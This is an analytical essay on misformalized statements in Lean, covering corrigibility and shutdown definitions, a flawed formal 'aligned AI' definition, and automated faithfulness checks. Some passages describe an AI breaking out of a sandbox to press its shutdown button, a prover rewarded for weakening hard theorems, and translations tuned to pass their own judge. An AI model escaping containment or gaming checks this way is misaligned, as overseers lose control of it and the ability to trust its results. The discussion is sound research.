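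Other researchers would remove a requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several versions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version forbids the agent from preventing or causing the button press. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. An agent that asks people to switch it off when it detects such a danger therefore passes Thorstad's definition but may fail Thornley's. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down.

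Researchers also differ on which environments count. Thorstad ties the requirements to stated circumstances and concentrates on those where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which is about AI systems that learn what people value, asks for a button that works across "a broad range of cases" where the designers have made mistakes, such as a wrong reward function. Both are more sensible than "some environment" or "every environment", but someone still has to express "a broad range" as a condition in Lean.

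### A Lean definition of an aligned AI

At least one published paper defines aligned preferences in Lean, and the definition contains errors of this kind. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes a classic theorem that derives expected utility maximization from axioms about preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The paper later defines what it means for an AI's preferences to be aligned with people's.

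One clause has the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". The clause requires that for any lottery *p* that gives some catastrophe a positive probability, there is a lottery *q* that the AI ranks at least as high as *p*. Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so *q* can be *p*, and even an AI that prefers catastrophe to everything else satisfies the clause. Requiring the AI to rank *q* strictly higher would give the clause some content, because the AI's favorite lottery could not then carry any risk of catastrophe, but a catastrophe could still be its second choice.

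Another clause is supposed to make the AI defer to clear human preferences, but it appears to be backwards. Suppose people prefer a cure to a plague. Then anything they rank no higher than the plague, they also rank no higher than the cure. When this condition holds, the clause requires the AI to rank *the plague* at least as high as the cure. The clause is correct only if the symbol for human preferences points the opposite way from the symbol for the AI's, and nothing in the code suggests that it does.

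Li also writes that the framework proves that reward models learned from suitable data have complete and transitive preferences. The printed code declares this as an axiom, and the axiom is false. In the code, a reward model's preference relation compares expected utilities by default, but Lean lets a user replace the default. For example, if a dataset contains only the comparison *p* over *q*, a model that prefers *p* to *q* and makes no other comparison fits the data. Its preferences are not complete, so the axiom leads to a contradiction. With the default relation, the axiom is unnecessary, because comparisons between numbers are always complete and transitive.

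These definitions are an application at the end of the paper, and the classic theorem doesn't depend on them. They matter here because the paper describes them as formal foundations for alignment with "machine-checked guarantees", and someone could cite a theorem about "aligned AI preferences" without reading the definition.

### Missing definitions, readers and warning signs

Li had to define lotteries and preferences as well as alignment, which is typical of work outside the areas Mathlib covers well. Even *Formal Conjectures*, which draws more than half of its statements from number theory and combinatorics, needs 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. Readers have to check every such definition themselves.

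Gaps in Mathlib also influence what people choose to formalize. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), a paper on machine-learning theory, has Lean proofs of two of its theorems, chosen because they were central to the paper and because Mathlib already had enough material to build on. That is a reasonable way to choose theorems, but formalizing a particular conjecture becomes risky when someone replaces a concept Mathlib lacks with a similar one it has.

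Someone then has to notice the replacement. The same paper notes that formalization has traditionally required expertise in both the mathematics and the proof assistant, and that language models have made it much more practical. But the models have made writing a statement easier to a greater extent than judging one. If the number of people who know both Lean and corrigibility stays small while machine-written statements multiply, each statement will get less of their attention.

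A reader who checks a formal definition of corrigibility has few known answers to test it against, unlike a reader checking a formalization of the Hadamard conjecture, which has settled cases. The closest equivalents for corrigibility are small examples like the coin toss and the do-nothing agent. These are useful, but people invented them to show what is wrong with a proposal, and passing them all doesn't show that a definition is right. Some possible tests are also disputed, such as the agent that asks for its own shutdown.

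An unexpectedly easy proof is also a weaker sign of misformalization in this field. If a prover settled the Goldbach conjecture in ten lines, mathematicians would suspect the formal statement was wrong, because they have tried to prove the conjecture for centuries. An alignment conjecture may be a year old, and perhaps nobody has seriously attempted it. The no-coincidence conjecture is an exception, since known barriers suggest that it is hard. Short proofs are also normal in alignment theory. In *Corrigibility*, the proof that the compensated agent shuts down only cites one equation, and the result is still useful.

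*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* has an "informal theorem" that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof would take a few lines, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Among other things, the theorem assumes that developers will first try an AI strong enough to break out of an inner sandbox but not strong enough to be dangerous, that this AI will immediately break out and press its shutdown button, and that developers will then stop building stronger ones. The paper acknowledges how strong each assumption is, including the requirement that the AI correctly pursue its intended goal. A Lean version would be easy to check but also easy to misreport, because people are much more likely to quote the conclusion than the assumptions.

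### What the repairs in mathematics suggest

The repair record of Formal Conjectures seems to count against this argument. If vague wording were the main danger, it would probably have caused many of the library's errors, but only 39 of the 291 repairs (13%) concerned unstated conventions or faults in the source.

That share probably understates the problem for alignment, because the library is a selective sample. Its problems come largely from lists that specialists have read for years, in subjects where the main terms have standard definitions, so little could go wrong except the translation into Lean. The library also contains only problems that somebody thought they could state in Lean, which would exclude most claims about agents and corrigibility.

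Translation errors will still occur in alignment, and they may well remain the majority. If alignment statements had the same 252 translation errors but five times as many errors from vague or faulty sources, 195 instead of 39, source errors would make up 44% of the two combined. The reversed clause in Li's definition looks like an ordinary translation error.

The compensated agent from *Corrigibility* could also be misformalized. Its choices depend on the expected result if nobody presses the shutdown button, and calculating this involves dividing by the probability that nobody does. If an action makes the press certain, that probability is 0 and the expression is undefined in ordinary mathematics. A direct translation into Lean would give it the value 0. If the agent's goal is to keep some quantity low, so that all its other options score below zero, the formal agent would prefer to guarantee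 its own shutdown.

The repair record is a good reason to look for ordinary slips first, in alignment as elsewhere, but it is less informative about the errors that are hardest to find. A Lean user can compare a translation with its source, and Ben Green could clarify his own problem. But someone who poses a question about corrigible agents may never have decided which environments count, in which case the formal statement has no intended meaning to match. Several formal statements could each be a fair version of the question and have different answers.

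### Whether to formalize vague claims at all

One response is that this is why people should formalize such claims. Anyone who writes the shutdown conjecture in Lean has to choose a quantifier for the environment, which is a good way to discover that the question was incomplete. Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 led to a better informal problem, and alignment researchers have more to gain from this process than number theorists do.

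The errors in Li's definition also support this view. The claim "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes" is hard to dispute in English, but in Lean a reader can see that the clause allows *q* to equal *p* and can propose a stricter version.

But while Lean forces a formalizer to choose a reading, they can still choose badly or not mention that there was a choice. The finished theorem looks the same either way, so the benefit depends on what people publish with it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, is a good model. Its appendix matches each result to its Lean code and lists "non-vacuity witnesses", examples showing that a theorem's hypotheses can be satisfied. Where a result depends on statistical facts that weren't derived in Lean, the code includes them as explicit hypotheses, which are marked in the tables. The witnesses rule out one way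 for a theorem to be vacuous, though they can't show that it answers the right question.

A proof engineer with four years' experience using proof assistants, who had also made several attempts at solving alignment, has warned against building alignment strategies on formal proof. The engineer's main objection is that a specification is only a model of the world, and that mismatches between the two do more damage than mismatches between the specification and the software. The engineer also argues that practical specification languages can't express what people care about most, such as whether a system is deceptive, and that a proof nobody understands should count only as evidence. The last point is too cautious about the proof itself, because Lean checks proofs reliably, but it is sound advice about the statement being proved.

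In the discussion that followed, somebody suggested the more modest use of writing down the assumptions behind each alignment proposal in a proof assistant to compare them. The engineer was skeptical of this too, because formal methods take assumptions as given, while most of the work in such a young field is finding out what people are implicitly assuming.

The engineer's warnings are convincing when the goal is to certify that a real AI system is safe, but weaker when the goal is to find out what a claim means by formalizing it. *Corrigibility* reduced a vague hope to a model with three time steps, and that model exposed the problem with the coin. The paper disclaims any plan to attach such buttons to real agents and expects the eventual theory to look nothing like its framework.

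They also did all of this without a proof assistant. Most of the benefit came from writing exact definitions and trying them on small cases, and Lean would have added little to six short proofs. It therefore makes sense to write several formal versions of a vague alignment claim and test them on cases like the do-nothing agent before giving any to a prover. A prover given a single version too early will probably return a correct proof of that version, which will make it harder to persuade people that the original question is still open.

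## Tests of automated checks on formal statements

Reading formal statements carefully is slow, so several groups have built software that looks for misformalizations. Some of these tools examine only the formal statement, and others compare it with a second formalization or with the original wording.

### Looking for a missing condition

An exercise in the algebra textbook behind *LEAN-GAP* states that, for an odd prime *p* and a positive integer *n*, (1 + *p*)^(*p*^(*n*−1)) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*^*n*, but (1 + *p*)^(*p*^(*n*−2)) does not. The claim requires *n* to be at least 2, but the book omits this condition, as did the first Lean version. Lean evaluates *n* − 2 as 0 when *n* = 1, so for *p* = 3 the formal statement says that 4 does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, which is false.

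A static checker, a program that scans statements for known hazards, could flag this without proving the theorem. The ones that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built would handle it like this:

1. Find every subtraction of natural numbers in the statement, here *n* − 1 and *n* − 2.
2. Write down the guard for each, meaning the condition that makes the subtraction safe. The guards are 1 ≤ *n* and 2 ≤ *n*.
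3. Try to prove each guard from the hypotheses, by looking for it among them, by simplifying, and by linear arithmetic.
4. Report only the guards that remain unproved.

The hypothesis 0 < *n* implies 1 ≤ *n* but not 2 ≤ *n*, so the checker would ignore *n* − 1 and warn about *n* − 2. To avoid a warning, the hypotheses must imply that the denominator isn't 0 for division, and that the number isn't negative for a real square root.

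Proving guards removes many pointless warnings, but the automatic proofs succeed for only about 60% of the guards that hold. The checker still warns needlessly when a condition is part of a variable's type, such as a type of positive real numbers, or follows only through several definitions.

Other checkers look for different faults. One searches for counterexamples among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. The numbers 10,003 and 10,005, which AlphaProof used against the remark on Erdős Problem 730, would be far outside that range. Another tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other. It catches a statement that assumes both *x* < 0 and *x* > 0, but its simple tactics will miss a contradiction that takes substantial mathematics to find. A third reports variables that a statement introduces but never uses, which often means that the translation left out a condition.

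Language models can help separate real warnings from false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and asked four models which ones were real. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, with 83.3% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 treated essentially every warning as real and scored 68.5%, which is therefore roughly the score for not filtering at all. The published numbers are inconsistent, because DeepSeek-V3 is reported to have let through 17 false alarms from a set that contained only 13. If 13 is correct, accepting every warning would have scored 76%, and the best model's advantage shrinks to about 7 points.

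Filtering ProverBench's warnings with GPT-5.2 then cut them from 427 to 277 and kept every known real problem. In the 55-warning test, though, GPT-5.2 had discarded about one in six real problems, so it may well have discarded some undiscovered ones in ProverBench.

### Attempting the statement and its negation

A prover can search much further than a static checker, and a counterexample proves that the formal statement is false, which a warning about *n* − 2 does not. Harmonic's prover Aristotle found the counterexample *n* = 1, *p* = 3 to the textbook exercise, and Lee and colleagues then added the condition that *n* is at least 2.

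A disproof of an open conjecture could be a real discovery rather than a sign of a misformalized statement, so a more informative test is to leave out the conclusion and have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the statement is vacuous. The exception is a conjecture that something doesn't exist. To prove that there are no odd perfect numbers, for example, one would assume that *n* is odd and perfect and derive a contradiction, so success would prove the conjecture.

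### Testing the definitions

Test statements catch errors in new definitions before anyone uses those definitions in a conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* also has 608 basic lemmas about its definitions. Together, the lemmas and test statements make up 36.4% of the library. Many of the tests are easy to prove with `decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by calculation.

The faulty definition of polynomial growth described earlier required the bound *C* · *n*^*d* to hold even at *n* = 0. A simple test would have been to try to prove that the integers satisfy it. Moving up or down by 1 at each step reaches 2*n* + 1 integers in at most *n* steps, and 2*n* + 1 is at most 3*n* for every *n* from 1 on, so the integers have polynomial growth. Anyone who tried to prove this from the faulty definition would have got stuck, because the bound fails at *n* = 0.

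A definition also needs to be tested on examples that should not satisfy it. Suppose the formalizer had let *C* depend on *n*. Every group in which finitely many elements are reachable at each step would then count as having polynomial growth, since *C* could be the number of reachable elements. The integers and every other positive example would still pass. The mistake would show up only in a test on a group that should not have the property, such as one that grows exponentially.

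### A wrong statement that passes

Suppose somebody formalizing the Goldbach conjecture writes:

*For every even number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q with p = q + n.*

This statement is about differences of primes, while Goldbach's question is about sums. It contains no subtraction or division, uses all its variables, and has consistent hypotheses. The small cases hold, since 7 = 3 + 4 and 11 = 5 + 6. It uses Mathlib's own definition of a prime, which would pass any test. A prover that can't settle the Goldbach conjecture will probably fail on this statement too, and the two failures will look the same.

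None of the checks so far uses information about what the author wanted to ask. They can find a broken statement, but nothing is wrong with this one as a conjecture, so finding the error requires something to compare the statement with.

### Proving that two formalizations are equivalent

If a trusted formal statement exists, software can test whether a new one is equivalent to it. These tests are called BEq, for bidirectional equivalence. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* introduced a widely used version, BEq+, along with ProofNet#. BEq+ replaces both proofs with `sorry` and tries to prove each theorem from the other with a fixed sequence of tactics. Renaming variables or reordering hypotheses does not change the result.

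BEq+ has to use fairly weak tactics to check whether two formal statements are versions of the same theorem. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a perfect prover would find the Pythagorean theorem equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem by proving each without using the other. BEq+ avoids this because simple tactics can often derive one version of a theorem from another but can't prove a hard theorem outright.

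The protection disappears when theorems are easy. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reference statement that *n* + 0 = *n* for every *n*, and a translation that covers only 3 + 0 = 3. Lean's tactics can prove both immediately, so BEq+ accepts the special case as equivalent to the general theorem. Their extended version of BEq+ first checks whether the tactics can prove either statement alone. If so, it rejects the match unless the proof in each direction directly used the other statement.

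Hirtz and colleagues applied a stronger test to their translation system, Sage. They compared 91 of its translations of International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal statements that people had written for Compfiles, a public collection, and a language model wrote the proofs of equivalence.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Lean accepted a genuine proof of equivalence | 70 |
| Nobody proved the pair equivalent or inequivalent | 11 |
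| The human reference was faulty or unfinished | 8 |
| The proof established both statements separately | 1 |
| Only Sage's translation was at fault | 1 |

Of the 21 pairs without a genuine proof, only one clearly failed because of Sage alone. Many of the unresolved pairs describe the same objects differently. In a 1970 problem, for instance, one statement represents points as pairs of coordinates and the other uses Mathlib's Euclidean space. A failed equivalence test is therefore a reason to inspect the pair, but only weak evidence that the translation is wrong.

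The faulty references show why the trusted statement must itself be correct. A 1972 problem asks for a proof that any ten two-digit numbers include two disjoint groups with the same sum. The human-written version allowed both groups to be empty, which makes the statement trivial, while Sage's version required them to be nonempty. In a 2001 problem, the English description in Compfiles had "at most one" where the Lean code had "at least one", and Sage had followed the English.

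One of the eight alleged faults is debatable. Another problem from 1972 involves two functions satisfying *f*(*x* + *y*) + *f*(*x* − *y*) = 2*f*(*x*)*g*(*y*), where *f* is not always 0 and |*f*(*x*)| is never more than 1. The task is to show that |*g*(*y*)| is never more than 1 either. The human reference assumed only that |*f*| has some upper bound. If *M* is its least upper bound, then |*f*(*x*)| · |*g*(*y*)| is at most *M* for every *x*, and choosing *x* so that |*f*(*x*)| is close to *M* shows that |*g*(*y*)| is at most 1. So the reference correctly generalizes the problem, and whether it counts as faulty depends on how literal a translation should be.

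Most open conjectures have no trusted formal statement. Two independent translations can partly substitute for one, as they did for the natural latent conjecture, but both might copy the same omission from the source. Two careful translators of the textbook exercise could easily have written 0 < *n*, as the book does, and they could then have proved in Lean that their false statements were equivalent. Translators could also share a habit, such as writing the average of two natural numbers as (*a* + *b*) / 2 and forgetting that Lean rounds down.

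### Translating back into words

In back-translation, a language model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original problem. This needs no formal reference. It would expose the false Goldbach statement at once, because the translation would read "the difference of two primes" instead of "the sum of two primes".

Back-translation works less well for errors that depend on Lean's conventions. Hirtz and colleagues point out that 1 / 2 in the natural numbers is 0, but a model may well translate it as "half", so the back-translation matches the original and hides the error. Karazoupis's altered Goldbach statement could pass in the same way, since a reader would naturally take (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 to mean that *p* + *q* equals *n*. A fluent translator tends to write what the author probably meant, which can hide the errors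 this check is supposed to find.

Some systems translate a long statement piece by piece, which can introduce errors about which quantifier governs which variable. Comparing texts can also produce false alarms, because a faithful statement may be translated back into unfamiliar words.

### Language models as judges

A language model can instead read the informal problem and the Lean code together. This can work well. One exercise in *LEAN-GAP* is to prove that the inverse of a product *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ in a group is the product of the inverses in reverse order. Lee and colleagues report that a Lean version written by hand left the inverses in their original order, and that Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the error and suggested a correction.

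To measure how reliable such judges are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected 92 benchmark problems, mostly from community error reports and comparisons between original and corrected datasets. They asked each model six questions about every problem, one for each type of error, for a total of 552 answers per model.

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91, meaning that it found 91% of the labeled errors. Its precision was only 0.24, so about three quarters of its alarms were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score:

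| Type of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Missing or extra condition | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifier or indexing | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong number system or domain | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Fault in the informal problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Wrong logical structure | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The published rates imply that roughly 84 of the 552 answers should have been "yes". GPT-5.2 found about 76 of those errors and raised about 240 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 54.6%. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 85% without finding any errors.

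The scoring counted a real error reported under the wrong heading as a false alarm, even though the headings overlap. For example, the prompts define "wrong domain" to include division that drops the remainder, but one of their examples, a statement where 1/2 becomes 0, is labeled "definition mismatch". Precision would probably have been higher if the models had been asked only whether anything was wrong with a statement.

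The choice of problems has the opposite effect. They came from places where people had already reported or corrected errors, so faulty statements were far more common than in an ordinary benchmark. When most statements are faithful, a judge has more chances to raise false alarms and fewer to raise correct ones. The test therefore does not reliably show how many false alarms a judge would raise on a new library, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such models only to choose which statements a person should read first.

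### Judges compared with people

Sage has a more elaborate judge, which scores each statement on seven aspects, such as missing conditions and overall match, and passes it only if all seven scores are good enough. The judge runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Hirtz and colleagues tested the judge on two public collections of formal statements already labeled as faithful or unfaithful.

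| | ConsistencyCheck | ProofNetVerif |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 859 | 3,752 |
| Agreement with the labels | 85.7% | 88.8% |
| Agreement from always giving the commoner label | 66.4% | 69.6% |
| Share of passed statements labeled unfaithful | 12% | 18% |

These results are much better than those of the 92-problem test, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The last row matters most to anyone using the judge without reading the statements. According to the labels, between one in eight and one in five of the statements the judge passed were wrong.

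Hirtz and colleagues also asked three people proficient in Lean to rate 45 drafts chosen to be difficult, including 25 that compiled but had subtle errors of meaning. The judge agreed with the majority of the three on 71.1% of the drafts. The researchers had classified 30 of the 45 as unfaithful, so if the raters agreed with that classification, a judge that rejected every draft would have done almost as well, scoring 67%.

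For the Olympiad comparison, the researchers used a different judge, based on Google's Gemma 4 31B model. A statement passed only if the judge approved it in all four readings. All 91 of Sage's translations passed, but at least two were flawed. One used a subtraction that Lean cuts off at zero, and another omitted the condition that a sum has at least one term. Repeating the check with the same model removes some random mistakes, but not errors that the model misses every time.

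Jana and colleagues compared a judge with an equivalence test on a much larger scale. They had Claude describe theorems from two Lean libraries in ordinary language, and had Claude Opus 5 translate the descriptions back into Lean. They ran both the equivalence test BEq+ and FormalRx, a language model trained to judge formalizations, on the 16,570 translations that compiled. The two disagreed on 4,033, or 24%.

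In 2,638 of those cases, FormalRx accepted a statement that BEq+ had not matched to the original. The paper describes these as certified to be inequivalent, but BEq+ had only failed to find a proof of equivalence, which the Olympiad comparison showed often happens with faithful translations. In the other 1,395 cases, FormalRx rejected a statement that BEq+ had matched. Many of these rejections are probably FormalRx's mistakes. Others could be easy theorems that BEq+ wrongly matched, or cases where Claude's description already differed from the original theorem, since FormalRx checked statements against the description rather than the original that BEq+ used.

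A simpler test used 70 theorems, translated from another library, whose conclusion was literally `True`. FormalRx accepted 10 of them as faithful. A text search would have rejected all 70, so it makes sense to run simple mechanical checks even when a language model reads every statement.

### Using a check as a target

A check can become less reliable once a system revises its statements to pass it. Sage sends its judge's criticisms back to the translator, which revises the statement for up to five rounds. Hirtz and colleagues compared this with a version in which the translator received only Lean's error messages. Both versions translated 300 competition problems with access to the solutions. The table shows how many statements compiled and passed each judge.

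| Feedback to the translator | Passed Sage's own judge | Passed the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Error messages and the judge's criticisms | 93.7% | 77.3% |

Revising the statements in response to the criticisms raised the pass rate by 19 points with the judge that wrote the criticisms and by about 2 points with the outside judge, Gemma. Before the revisions, the two judges had passed almost the same share of statements. Most of the 19-point gain therefore seems to come from fitting the statements to one particular judge, perhaps partly because the same Qwen model both translated and judged them.

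The criticisms helped more when the translator didn't have the solutions, raising the outside judge's pass rate from 42.7% to 50.3%. That judge is also biased, because the examples in its instructions favor statements that contain the answer, while Sage deliberately leaves unknown answers out. By another model's count, 77% of Sage's rejected statements had been criticized for omitting the answer. So the outside judge probably underrates Sage here, and neither judge's pass rate directly measures faithfulness.

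AIProver uses an equivalence test as a training reward instead. The system translates theorems and proofs into Lean, and Jana and colleagues reward it partly for proving the right theorem:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, theorem equivalent to the reference | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Complete proof, theorem provably weaker or stronger | 0.60 |
| Incomplete proof, theorem equivalent to the reference | 0.50 |
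| Complete proof, no implication found either way | 0.30 |

This is much better than rewarding any proof that Lean accepts, which would give the same reward for the right theorem and the wrong one. The rule against theorems that the tactics can prove alone also stops the system from earning credit for matching the reference with `True`. But the system still has some reason to weaken a hard theorem, because a complete proof of a weaker version earns 0.60, while an honest unfinished attempt at the right one earns 0.50. The paper doesn't report whether AIProver learned to do this.

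The final evaluation used different checks from the training, which is a strength. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each compared the Lean theorem with a version in another proof language, where one existed. Each also translated the theorem back into words and compared the translation with the original text. A theorem passed only if both models approved it in every comparison. On 771 difficult theorems, training and improvements to the surrounding software raised the share with code that compiled from 57.6% to 94.8%. The share with a complete proof of the right theorem, according to these checks, rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. When Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, used AIProver as an assistant, all the theorems compiled and 79.8% passed the checks.

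These figures count a theorem as solved if any of four attempts passes, so a judge has four chances to make a mistake. On ProofNetVerif, Sage's judge passed about 8% of the unfaithful statements. If a judge with that error rate checked four unfaithful attempts at the same theorem, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one 28% of the time. Requiring several favorable verdicts should lower this rate considerably, provided the models don't all miss the same errors.

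## Whether the match can be checked without human judgment

Today's automated checks miss some misformalizations, and better models will presumably miss fewer. That doesn't settle whether anything could confirm a match without human judgment, but a short argument shows that a proof assistant can't do it alone.

### The regress argument

Lean cannot directly check that a formal statement *F* means the same thing as an informal question *Q*, because it can compare *F* only with something else written in Lean. Somebody first has to write *Q* as a formal statement *Q*₁. Lean can then check a proof that *F* and *Q*₁ are equivalent, but that proof doesn't show that *Q*₁ matches *Q*. Proving that would require another formal version, *Q*₂, which would also have to be checked against *Q*.

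The final check has to compare a formal statement with what somebody meant, which Lean can't do. That comparison could still be reliable, and it might not require a person.

Proving that two definitions are equivalent can still be useful, because a reader can then check whichever is easier to compare with the informal statement. Textbooks usually require every element of a group to have an inverse that works on both sides. Seewoo Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that Lean's definition requires only a left inverse, because one can prove that it also works on the right. A reader who has seen this short proof can check the familiar definition instead of Lean's.

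Translating Lean code back into English doesn't end the regress either, because somebody would still have to establish that the back-translation is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues make this point about proofs.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe a protocol that ends with a human check. Two copies of GPT-5 take turns proposing and criticizing a proof in ordinary language, and the model then writes the result in Lean. A person compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with the original, and Lean checks the rest. Le Duc and Liberti prove that any Lean proof the protocol accepts is a valid proof of the intended theorem, assuming that neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake.

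The protocol has no way to check the assumption about the person, so the regress argument applies here in another form. The human work of formalization was also taking much longer than expected when the paper came out, and Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues make a much more ambitious claim, that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". They base it on a theorem about definitions like the following one.

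A textbook author has a program that lists every polynomial with integer coefficients in the variables *n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *N* as the least natural number *n* for which the equation

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The identity holds for every number, but *N* may not exist. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 solve the equation for every *n*. There is no *n* without a solution, so *r* is undefined.

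Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark. But Lean accepts the proof if the remark is translated directly, because Mathlib's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which gives *N* = 0 and *r* = 1.

The "ambiguity" in their theorem is whether *N* exists. A translator that always either translates faithfully or declines would have to determine this. They prove that if *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can do so for every polynomial, even one that can look up the answer to any case of the halting problem.

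### How the hierarchy works

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm solves it, but an algorithm can compute the answer in the limit. It runs the program for *s* steps and answers "yes" if the program has stopped and "no" otherwise. As *s* grows, the answer changes at most once and ends up correct, although an observer who sees "no" can never be sure it is final. The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) counts how many limits of this kind a problem needs, which is one for the halting problem.

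Deciding whether *N* exists takes two limits. For numbers *s* and *t*, let the algorithm answer "yes" if some *n* up to *s* has no solution in which every *x*ᵢ is at most *t*.

1. Keep *s* fixed and let *t* grow. The answer settles on whether some *n* up to *s* has no solution at all.
2. Then let *s* grow. The answer settles on whether *N* exists.

To show that one limit isn't enough, Bastounis and colleagues turn programs into polynomials:

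1. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, every program has a polynomial *p* such that *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input *n*. Nine unknowns are enough, which is where the condition on *k* comes from.
2. For this polynomial, *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is a standard example of a problem harder than the halting problem. Anyone who could always tell whether *N* exists could solve it.

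The theorem extends to more complicated definitions of *N*, in which "for every" and "there is" alternate more times. Each extra alternation requires one more limit. No finite number of limits is enough for a translator that must handle all these definitions, which is what Bastounis and colleagues mean by "harder than any computational problem". The task is about as hard as deciding the truth of every statement in arithmetic.

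### What the theorem leaves open

The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on most of the misformalizations in the repair records.

A translator doesn't need to know whether *N* exists, just as nobody needs to know whether the Goldbach conjecture is true to state it. The translator can write "if *N* is the least number with no solution, then the identity holds". This is vacuous when *N* doesn't exist, but a prover can try separately to show that *N* exists. The translator can also write "there is a least number with no solution, and the identity holds", which is false when *N* doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell analyzed phrases like "the present King of France" in this second way in 1905. The translator can produce either version mechanically for any polynomial.

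Bastounis and colleagues could reply that neither version is what the author wrote, because the author took for granted that *N* exists. They may be right, but the disagreement would then be about what counts as a faithful translation, which a theorem about algorithms can't settle.

Undefined objects do come up in ordinary mathematics. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of steps that *n* takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule. Consider the claim that *T*(*n*) is at most 1,000*n* for every positive *n*. A proof of this on paper would also prove the Collatz conjecture, because *T*(*n*) has to exist. But if the Lean definition uses the least-element operation, any number that never reached 1 would get *T*(*n*) = 0 and satisfy the bound. A formalizer can avoid this, without knowing whether the Collatz conjecture is true, by stating that *n* reaches 1 within 1,000*n* steps.

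The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out an algorithm that is right about every polynomial, but does not show how often a good algorithm would fail on the definitions that people actually write. It applies only to translators that must always give a definite answer. A translator that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid mistakes altogether, though it will sometimes be unhelpful. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator that avoids mistakes this way would have to give that answer in many cases.

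No mathematician can decide for every polynomial whether *N* exists, and there is no good reason to think that human reasoning can solve problems that no algorithm can. So the theorem is not a reason to prefer a human checker to a machine.

Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, summarizes the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof well: compiling shows that the pieces of the code fit together, but not that they correspond to the text. But Pareschi gives the theorem too much weight by citing it as a formal reason for leaving the question of correspondence open. In Problem 741, "density" has only three possible readings, and a program that prints "upper density" gives the right answer if that is what Erdős meant. His meaning is hard to determine because the evidence is thin, and no amount of computing power would supply more.

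### Replacing a vague concept

A vague question may have no exact meaning to recover. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". He proposed that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and, as far as the other standards allow, simple.

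An explication doesn't have to closely match the concept it replaces. People used to count whales as fish, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes them. The new concept fits the old usage less well, but zoologists can say far more about the animals it covers. Carnap therefore thought people could ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or better than another one, but that it made little sense to ask whether it is true.

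The natural latent conjecture is a small, successful example of replacing an informal phrase with an exact one. "Comparable error" had no exact meaning, but "error at most *C* times as large, for a fixed *C*" is close to it, exact, and good enough to prove theorems with. It seems right to think about a formal definition of "corrigible" or "agent" in the same way.

Explication also makes it easy to excuse a bad translation, because a formalizer who has quietly weakened a conjecture can call the result a more fruitful replacement. Readers can judge that claim only if they know that something has been replaced, so a theorem about an explicated concept should come with a statement of what changed. Someone must still judge whether the replacement is good enough, even though the person who posed the question no longer has to confirm that it is what they meant.

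### Squeezing an informal notion

One can sometimes *prove* that an exact concept matches an informal one, given a few informal premises. Georg Kreisel gave the best-known example in a 1967 paper. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), his argument still plays a role in debates about logical validity.

It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over objects. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises because of their logical form, whatever they are about. "Everybody admires somebody, so there is somebody whom everybody admires" isn't valid, because if there are just two people and each admires only the other, the premise is true and the conclusion is false.

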